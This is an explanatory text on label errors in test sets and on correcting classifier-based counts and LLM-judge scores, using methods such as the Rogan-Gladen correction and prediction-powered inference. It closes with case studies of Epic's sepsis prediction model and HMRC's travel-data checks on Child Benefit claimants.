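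Language models also differ in how readily they mark a label as wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an automated method to pick out 450 suspicious items from a test set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 of the labels as wrong. At least two of three models marked 118 as wrong, and all three marked 38. The share of suspicious labels counted as wrong is therefore 42% if Gemini's result is enough, or 8% if all three models must agree.

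### Label errors in published test sets

Some labels in standard test sets are wrong, though many researchers still treated them as correct in 2021. That year, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten of these sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used a trained classifier to find the most doubtful labels, then showed each one, with its example, to five online workers. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10% in one of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, workers rejected 2,916 labels, or about 6%.

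This figure was a minimum, because nobody had checked the labels the classifier accepted. When experts checked 1,000 of those in ImageNet, they judged 16% to be wrong, which brings the total to nearly 20%. However, in more than half of these cases the label was right and the photograph also showed something else. If such photographs count as correctly labelled, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%.

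Two other projects relabelled the ImageNet photographs, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares their results. One project's labels imply that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and the other's imply 15.7%. The projects agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of photographs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.4. Both find the original label wrong for only about 6% of photographs. Even after years of work on ImageNet, its estimated error rate depends heavily on who relabels it and what rule they use.

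Label errors are concentrated among the cases that classifiers get wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet, and all of them misclassified the same 1,892 photographs. Of the photographs whose labels could be clearly judged, 61% had a wrong label. Developers often build harder tests by keeping only the cases that current models fail, so they may collect mislabelled ones.

Audits of language-model benchmarks have found similar problems. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to find items that stronger models were less likely to answer as recorded. Language models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. In one, the answer labelled as better stated that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were carried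 over unnoticed from an older dataset into a newer one. Because language models were used both to find the suspicious items and to judge them, any misconception that strong models share would count as an error in the benchmark.

Expert review does not always catch such faults. Three software engineers had vetted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to decide automatically whether a program repair is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct repairs.

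OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The largest disagreement was over tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers reported more than twice as often as the agents did.

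The effect of these errors depends on what the test measures. Correcting 6% of the labels can change a model's accuracy by at most six percentage points, and Northcutt and colleagues found that removing the errors left the ranking of ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled photographs alone, the model that best matched the original labels fell from first to 29th of 34 once the labels were corrected. Errors matter more when a company measures sensitivity to rare harm, because the result can halve if 1% of the labels are wrong.

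### Repairing the labels

Several independent labellers can remove most slips. If three people each mislabel 1% of harmless conversations at random, a majority vote mislabels about 30 of the 99,000 instead of 990, and the measured sensitivity rises from 41% to 78%. A vote does not help when all three misread the definition in the same way. Tang and Qu drew human panels from BLiMP's judges. Going from one judge to five raised the precision of rejections from 16% to 32%, but the panels caught about the same share of faulty pairs.

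When positives are rare, the company can avoid most of the expense of labelling everything three times by having new labellers reread only the conversations marked as harmful, mixed with others so that they cannot guess the earlier label. This corrects most of the labels that wrongly mark a conversation as harmful, which are the errors that distort measured sensitivity most. It does not correct the labels of harmful conversations that the first labellers missed, and these errors inflate measured sensitivity if the labellers tend to miss the same conversations as the classifier.

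In adjudication, an expert or the labellers together settle the cases where labels differ, so it does not catch mistakes that every labeller made. In the expert review of ImageNet, reviewers spent about 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with five seconds for the online workers. They initially disagreed on 23% of the photographs and then settled those cases together.

Rechecking only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree works very well when labelling errors are independent of the classifier's, but it misses errors that the two share. In the running example with independent errors, correct rechecks of the 3,130 disagreements would remove 970 of the 990 false "positives" and give a sensitivity of 80.4%. If the labels share the classifier's mistakes, as in the last column of the earlier table, the same rechecks find nothing to correct, and the measured sensitivity stays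 at 91%.

The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using its results to revise the original table. In its example of 220 patients, rechecking the disagreements raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%, but its apparent sensitivity becomes 97.8% because six patients whom both tests missed still count as healthy. Such rechecks can only change labels in the new test's favour, so it would look better even if a coin toss decided them.

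Benchmark audits are often one-sided in a similar way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that its model often failed, so it could easily miss tests that accept wrong repairs. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items from Arabic benchmarks. The audit reviewed only items on which at least one strong model was marked wrong, and the paper acknowledges that faults in the remaining items went undetected.

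The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well and weight the results by each case's chance of selection. The FDA considers both this and a reliable method of rechecking necessary for an unbiased estimate. Rechecking agreements takes a lot of labelling when shared mistakes are rare, for the same reason that finding misses does.

Some cases have no clear answer, and labellers who must choose between "harmful" and "harmless" will guess. An "unclear" category lets them record their doubt instead. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) similarly proposes keeping medical questions that cannot be answered from the information given, with "not applicable" as the correct answer.

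The company should keep the unclear cases, like any other disputed ones. It can follow the FDA's advice on ambiguous test results and calculate each measure twice, counting the unclear cases once as harmful and once as harmless. Suppose an answer set has 100 clearly harmful conversations, of which the classifier catches 80, and 20 unclear ones, of which it flags 8. The classifier's sensitivity is 80% if the unclear ones are harmless and 73% if they are harmful. Guo did the same with photographs whose labels the annotators were unsure about, and the 61% error rate stayed between 60% and 63%. If the two results are far apart, the company needs a clearer definition of harm before it can measure how much its classifier misses.

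## Correcting reported counts with measured error rates

If the company reports its 2,780 flags as the number of harmful conversations, its figure will be almost three times the true number. The flagged share is a biased estimate of prevalence because it includes the false positives and leaves out the misses. These errors cancel only when they are equal in number, and here there are 1,980 false positives and 200 misses. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) calls this misclassification bias. Running the classifier on more conversations does not reduce it.

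Many organisations publish the classifier's error rates beside the raw count but don't correct the count. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) argues that researchers should also use the error rates to correct the result.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An earlier section gave the equation that connects the flagged share to the classifier's error rates:

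flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

An answer set supplies the sensitivity and specificity, which leaves prevalence as the only unknown. Collecting the terms that contain it gives

flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

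Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Machine-learning researchers also call it the adjusted count. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses that name.

For the company, the numerator is 0.0278 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.0078 and the denominator is 0.80 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.78, so the corrected prevalence is 1%, or 1,000 conversations. The same calculation also works in counts. If nothing were harmful, the classifier would still flag 2% of the 100,000 conversations, or 2,000. Each harmful conversation has an 80% chance of being flagged instead of 2%, so it adds 0.78 flags on average. The 780 flags above 2,000 therefore correspond to 780 / 0.78 = 1,000 harmful conversations. With the error rates of World B, the same 2,780 flags correspond to 5,000 harmful conversations.

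The denominator is Youden's J. If it is zero, the classifier flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate, so the number of flags contains no information about prevalence. A classifier that flags nothing is one example. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an LLM judge reported no defects in one set of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. Multiplying a count of zero still gives zero, so a reader who has only the judge's output cannot put a limit on the true rate.

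### Fragility when positives are rare

The correction is exact only if the measured error rates are exact. The next table shows what the company would calculate from its 2,780 flags if its measured specificity were slightly wrong.

| Specificity used | Corrected number of harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| 97.0% | below zero |
| 97.5% | about 360 |
| 98.0% | 1,000 |
| 98.5% | about 1,630 |
| 99.0% | about 2,250 |

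An error of half a percentage point in specificity changes the result by more than 60%. Sensitivity matters much less. If the company used a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, it would get about 1,150, and with 90% it would get about 890.

A random sample of 1,000 labelled conversations gave a specificity between 96.9% and 98.7%. The sample had looked adequate, but with that range the corrected count could be anything from zero to about 1,900.

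Dobi and colleagues make the same point about posts that break Pinterest's rules. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, about half of the measured violations are false. Even if the model also misses a tenth of real violations, the measured prevalence is 90% too high. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose prompts that minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

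Test errors also distort counts in medical surveys. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

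About four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence would be 5.7% if the test had cleared all 32, and negative if it had wrongly flagged two instead of one.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the way researchers often use the correction, because it can produce negative estimates and the researchers treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. Researchers can avoid the second problem by using the variance formula for estimated error rates in Rogan and Gladen's original paper. A negative estimate usually means that the true prevalence is low, the measured specificity is too low, or both.

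In an early Covid-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, about 1.5% of 3,330 participants tested positive for antibodies. The test's measured false positive rate was 0.5%, based on about two false positives in 401 samples. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data do not rule out a prevalence of zero, since the true false positive rate could have been high enough to explain every positive test. Its preferred range for prevalence is 0.4% to 1.8%, partly because nobody seriously believed that the county had no infections.

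*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) calculates how plausible each prevalence is for the same survey and finds a second peak at zero. The usual margin-of-error formula assumes a single peak, so its interval can be too narrow.

### Reporting scores from LLM judges

When an LLM judge marks a model's answers as correct or incorrect, the share it marks correct is biased in the same way. Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for these scores. A "positive" here is a correct answer, so positives are common and the correction is more stable.

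Their main example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so its raw score is 0.3 + 0.6 × true accuracy. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The raw score overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%. It also shrinks the gap between any two models' accuracies by 40%.

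The flagged share equals the true share at a crossover of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the chat company's classifier, the crossover is 9.1%, so the flagged share overstates the harmful share when fewer than about one conversation in eleven is harmful.

#### The interval

A corrected score is uncertain because the test set is finite and because the error rates come from a limited number of labels. Let p be the raw score on n test cases, and θ the corrected score. Let q1 be the sensitivity, measured on m1 labelled positives, and q0 the specificity, measured on m0 labelled negatives. The variance is approximately

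[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times its square root on either side of θ. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels, and they cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

Running the judge on more cases shrinks only the first term, so the number of labels soon limits the precision. The example judge has a J of 0.6, so the denominator makes the variance almost three times the value in the square brackets.

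Lee and colleagues state that about 200 labels, half of each kind, are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 when this judge gives a raw score of 0.3 on a very large test set. That number seems too low, because their formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 100 labels of each kind and reaches 0.1 only with about 180 of each kind. They may have meant 200 labels of each kind.

The example is also unusually favourable. The judge would give the same raw score, 0.3, to a model that was always wrong, so the corrected score is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At a raw score of 0.5, an equally narrow interval requires almost 900 labels.

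#### Dividing the labels between the two categories

Sensitivity and specificity are measured separately, so the labelled set need not contain positives and negatives in their natural proportions. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling at least ten of each kind as a pilot and then aiming for

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)).

More labels go to the more common category and to the one on which the judge makes more mistakes. At a raw score of 0.5, a set of 200 labelled answers for the example judge should include about 127 incorrect answers and 73 correct ones.

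This shortcut uses the raw score instead of the true share, which works badly when positives are rare. For the chat company, it gives a ratio of 11 harmless conversations to every harmful one, while minimising the variance directly gives about 35. The company also has to find its harmful conversations without relying on the classifier's flags.

In tests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six models using labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

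### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative does not use sensitivity or specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the classifier's average error directly and remove it:

1. Run the classifier on all the cases and average its outputs, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0.
2. Label a random sample of cases from the same source.
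3. For each labelled case, subtract the classifier's output from the label. The result is +1 for a miss, −1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct output.
4. Average these differences and add the result to the average from step 1.

Suppose the company labels 10,000 random conversations and finds 198 false positives and 20 misses. The average difference is (20 − 198) / 10,000, or −1.78%. Adding this to the flagged share of 2.78% gives 1%, again 1,000 conversations in 100,000.

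The method is right on average however bad the classifier is, provided the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases in question. Its variance is roughly the variance of the differences between labels and classifier outputs divided by the number of labels, plus the variance of the outputs divided by the number of unlabelled cases. If the classifier is rarely wrong, nearly all the differences are zero, so a few labels are enough to make the first term small. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

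The company could also ignore the classifier and count the harmful conversations in its random sample, which can be better when positives are rare. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of harmful conversations per 100,000, based on 10,000 randomly sampled, labelled conversations and 100,000 unlabelled ones.

| Method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 197 |
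| Prediction-powered inference | 156 |
| Labels alone | 99 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 89 |

The standard version of prediction-powered inference does worse than the labels alone because the classifier is wrong on 2.2% of conversations, while a rule that never flags anything would be wrong only on the 1% that are harmful. Roughly speaking, when positives are rare, the method helps only if the classifier is more accurate than that rule. It does much better when positives are common. If half of all conversations were harmful and the classifier were right on 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones, prediction-powered inference would need 40% as many labels as labelling alone, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would need 56%.

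The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the labels and uses the classifier only for an adjustment:

estimate = positive share among labelled cases + λ × (flagged share among unlabelled cases − flagged share among labelled cases).

If the labelled sample happens to have too many flagged conversations, it probably has too many harmful ones as well, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance. Setting λ to 1 gives the standard method, and setting it to 0 uses only the labels. For the company, the best value is about 0.26, which improves the estimate about as much as adding a quarter more labels would.

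With only two categories, this is nearly the same as a simpler calculation. The company multiplies its 2,780 flags by the precision in the labelled sample, multiplies its 97,220 unflagged conversations by the share of unflagged conversations in the sample that are harmful, then adds the two results. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* calls this the calibration estimator and lists it and the Rogan-Gladen correction as the two most promising methods.

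### Which method to trust

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for prediction-powered inference in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, with a random labelled sample and plenty of data, its variance is never larger than that of the Rogan-Gladen correction, and equals it only if the judge is perfect. They also prove that, when there are two categories, the tuned version is as precise as any such method can be.

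They then tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for a random tenth of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is almost the whole scale and therefore useless. However, the 40 to 50 labels alone would have given intervals about 0.25 wide, so the judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added little or nothing.

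Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan-Gladen can have a higher variance, but they prefer it because old labels remain usable when prevalence changes. Suppose harmful conversations in the running example rise from 1,000 to 3,000 the next month, while the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It now flags 4,340 conversations. If the company has only last month's labels, the methods give very different results:

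| Method, with last month's labels | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2,560 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | about 1,400 |

The tuned method is the least accurate of the three with old labels because it relies most on last month's prevalence, although it is the most precise with fresh labels. With a new random sample of labels, all three methods would be right on average.

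The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the labelled cases and the new ones. This assumption holds under the label shift described earlier, but generally fails under covariate shift. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's error rates may depend on the length or style of an answer, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately.

Fiedler shows that the assumption can fail badly when a team reuses one model's labels for another. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared labels put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate labels for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53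 ahead.

Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points did not contain the true value. On mathematics, where the judge's J did not clearly differ between the models, shared labels still produced a confident estimate of a 9-point gap between two models that were almost tied.

Prediction-powered inference cannot reuse one model's labels for another without becoming as unstable as the Rogan-Gladen correction. Fiedler proves that such reuse requires setting λ to 1/J, which makes the two methods identical.

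The choice therefore depends mainly on which labels are available. An organisation that can label a random sample of the cases it wants to count should use the tuned method, or count the labels alone if the classifier is poor. If it has only older labels, or a test set with extra positives, Rogan-Gladen is the better option, provided that J is well above zero and the organisation has good reason to think the error rates have not changed.

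A direct count from the labelled cases can also beat using those labels for a Rogan-Gladen correction. According to a formula by Lee and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to beat a direct count from the same number of labels, even if the judge can grade unlimited cases. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the general form of this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

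Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a score is raw or corrected, which method produced it, how many labels it used and whether they came from the same model. Reports should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals. If J is low, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better-looking result.

### Repeating the analysis with redrawn labels

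These formulas correct a single share. Researchers often use a classifier's outputs in a longer analysis, for which no simple formula may exist. They can then carry the errors through by simulation:

1. Measure on labelled samples how often flagged cases are truly positive, and how often unflagged ones are.
2. Give every case a new label at random, with those probabilities.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels.
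4. Do this many times and report how much the result varies.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* uses this approach to check whether AI agents that write more like their owners are also more likely to reveal private information about them. A language model had classified 44,588 posts. Each of 1,000 simulations counted a post as a real disclosure with a probability of 88% if the model had flagged it with high confidence, 58.9% if it had flagged it with medium confidence, and 1.7% if it had not flagged it. The researchers then recalculated which agents had disclosed anything and reran their regression. The association was positive in every simulation and statistically significant in 96.8% of them.

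The probabilities in step 2 have to be shares of flagged and unflagged cases. Sensitivity and specificity would be wrong here because they are shares of the cases in each true category, and step 2 draws the true category.

This is a good check on whether random errors could have produced the result, but it has two weaknesses. First, it treats the probabilities as exact, although the 1.7% comes from only six disclosures in 361 posts and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.6%. Drawing new probabilities in every simulation would fix that. *AuAu* does something similar for its corrected scores. It resamples the test data and the labelled data together, so its intervals reflect the uncertainty in both.

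The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the simulation gives every post in a group the same chance of being a real disclosure, whoever wrote it. If the language model misses more disclosures by agents that write unlike their owners, those errors alone could create the association, and the redrawn labels would preserve it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* finds that errors related to another variable in the analysis badly bias the uncorrected result, and that a standard method for filling in uncertain labels does not remove the bias. Researchers need enough labelled posts from agents that write like their owners, and from agents that don't, to check whether the error rates differ.

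Redrawing labels also tends to weaken a real association, because the new labels contain extra noise. An association that still appears after redrawing is therefore more credible, but its average size across the simulations is not a corrected estimate of its true size.

### Individual decisions

Correcting the total does not change any individual decision, even if the corrected total is exactly right. The company may know that about 1,000 conversations were harmful, but the correction does not show which 1,980 flags are false or which 200 harmful conversations the classifier missed.

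*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applies a correction to 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. A language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. Adjusting for the errors found in a human review lowered the figure to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. The adjusted figure is much better for planning services, but it doesn't show which flags are right, so an officer still has to read a flagged log to check it.

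Correcting the counts could have fixed the Michigan agency's fraud statistics, but only a review of each case could remove the 20,965 fraud findings that the agency rejected in 2016.

Totals for smaller groups also need their own error rates. If the classifier catches only 20% of harmful conversations in Portuguese and the company corrects the Portuguese count with the overall sensitivity of 80%, the corrected count will be less than a quarter of the true number, even if the specificity is the same in every language. The corrected total for all languages could still be right.

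## Why a good test result may not hold in use, and how repeated audits find out

A measured error rate applies to one version of a classifier, with one threshold and one definition of a positive, on the kind of cases sampled for the test. If any of these changes, the rate may no longer be accurate.

The mix of cases can change while the classifier stays the same. In the chat company's answer set, the classifier caught 87% of the harmful conversations in English and 20% of those in Portuguese, and one harmful conversation in ten was in Portuguese. If the company launches in Brazil and the Portuguese share rises to four in ten, overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, even though the classifier performs as well as before in each language.

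Precision also falls when positives become rarer. If a better assistant gives harmful advice half as often, precision drops from 29% to 17%, and reviewers may wrongly conclude that the classifier has got worse.

Some changes to the classifier are easier to overlook than a new threshold or a reworded prompt. The supplier of a language model may replace it with a newer version, or somebody may drop a routine check that used to remove doubtful flags.

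The definition of a positive can change too. Suppose the company decides that a wrong dose no longer counts as harmful if the assistant also tells the user to ask a pharmacist. If this reclassifies 200 of the 800 true positives and none of the misses, sensitivity falls to 75% and precision to 22%, even though the conversations and flags are the same.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. When University of Michigan researchers published what they called the model's first independent validation, 170 of Epic's customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals,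 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

That study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in 2021 and covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. It used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

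| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

As an earlier section mentioned, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It did so while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

The same table gives a negative predictive value of 95%, but only 7% of the patients developed sepsis, so a rule that never raised an alert would have scored 93%. A patient's risk was 6.6% without the model's result and 5.4% if the model raised no alert. Aquino quotes a doctor who looked at negative predictive values of 93% and 97% in Epic's own results and described a model tuned so that "we are not missing anybody", but high values are no evidence of that when a disease is this rare.

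The researchers also reported the model's AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from highest to lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

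Epic replied that the threshold was low. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have raised the sensitivity, which was only 33% at the low threshold. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC either, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

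Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics and might otherwise have been missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed did get antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore caught roughly 21% of the patients who most needed an alert, those whose doctors were late.

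#### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Much of the gap between the two AUCs may come from how each side labelled sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic developed its model using billing codes for sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss sepsis. The Michigan team instead combined public-health surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. But Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined onset and timing differently.

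An alert is of little use once a doctor suspects sepsis. A later study found that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began. Co-author Jenna Wiens suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect the clinician's own suspicion, HealthITAnalytics reports. If a model uses a doctor's orders as input, its output can match the doctor's diagnosis very well without providing an early warning.

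### Later versions of the sepsis model

The original model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compared nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions, possibly because very ill patients can resemble patients with sepsis even when they don't have it.

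Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The second version was better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the original's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version's precision was 13% to 26% and the original's was 7% to 14%.

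The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody would have known without a local test.

Even the 60% sensitivity figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as misses, because the model gave no usable warning, lowers sensitivity to between 42% and 54%.

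The alerts may also have affected the labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and the patient may then meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. But the sites had already been using alerts from the original model, so this comparison cannot show how much alerts in general affect the labels.

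In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without showing its scores to clinicians, so the scores could not influence the labels. They then evaluated the scores against three definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 encounters.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
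| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The broadest definition gives more than twice as many cases as the narrowest, and the AUC varies by 0.09 across definitions. A hospital that switched definitions between two tests could therefore mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the model.

Dutta and colleagues found that the second version, unlike the original, did about as well on scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or cultures. However, its AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis. The second version probably gives some real early warning, but less than one would expect from its headline AUC.

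The result also depends on whether testers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Other studies that counted predictions found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86 over similar periods, perhaps because their models had been trained locally. Still, nurses respond to individual alerts, so a test that counts patients will underestimate how many false alarms they handle.

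In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

### The UK child benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most claimants have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC, and the payments can continue for years. In a 2024 pilot to find them, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, which checked them against airline records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

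HMRC knew the records included people who had booked a flight but never taken it, so experienced staff looked up each match in the payroll tax records and dropped anyone who was evidently still working in Britain. HMRC then suspended payments to the rest and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

The pilot seemed successful, and in August 2025 HMRC began a much larger rollout. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares the results as of April 2026.

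| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Unresolved | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC had changed the procedure between the two. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the employment check too complicated for temporary staff to do at the start. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process. The Home Office data also covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

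The 54% and 38% figures both count the people cleared by the initial check as wrongly matched, so dropping the check cannot explain the fall between them. Dropping it did expose those people to a suspension. In the pilot, HMRC suspended payments only to the 3,656 claimants who remained after the check, and 61% of them were ineligible. In the rollout it suspended all 23,794, of whom 38% were ineligible. If it had removed the 5,327 first, the figure would have been 49%. The missing check therefore accounts for roughly half of the fall from 61% to 38%.

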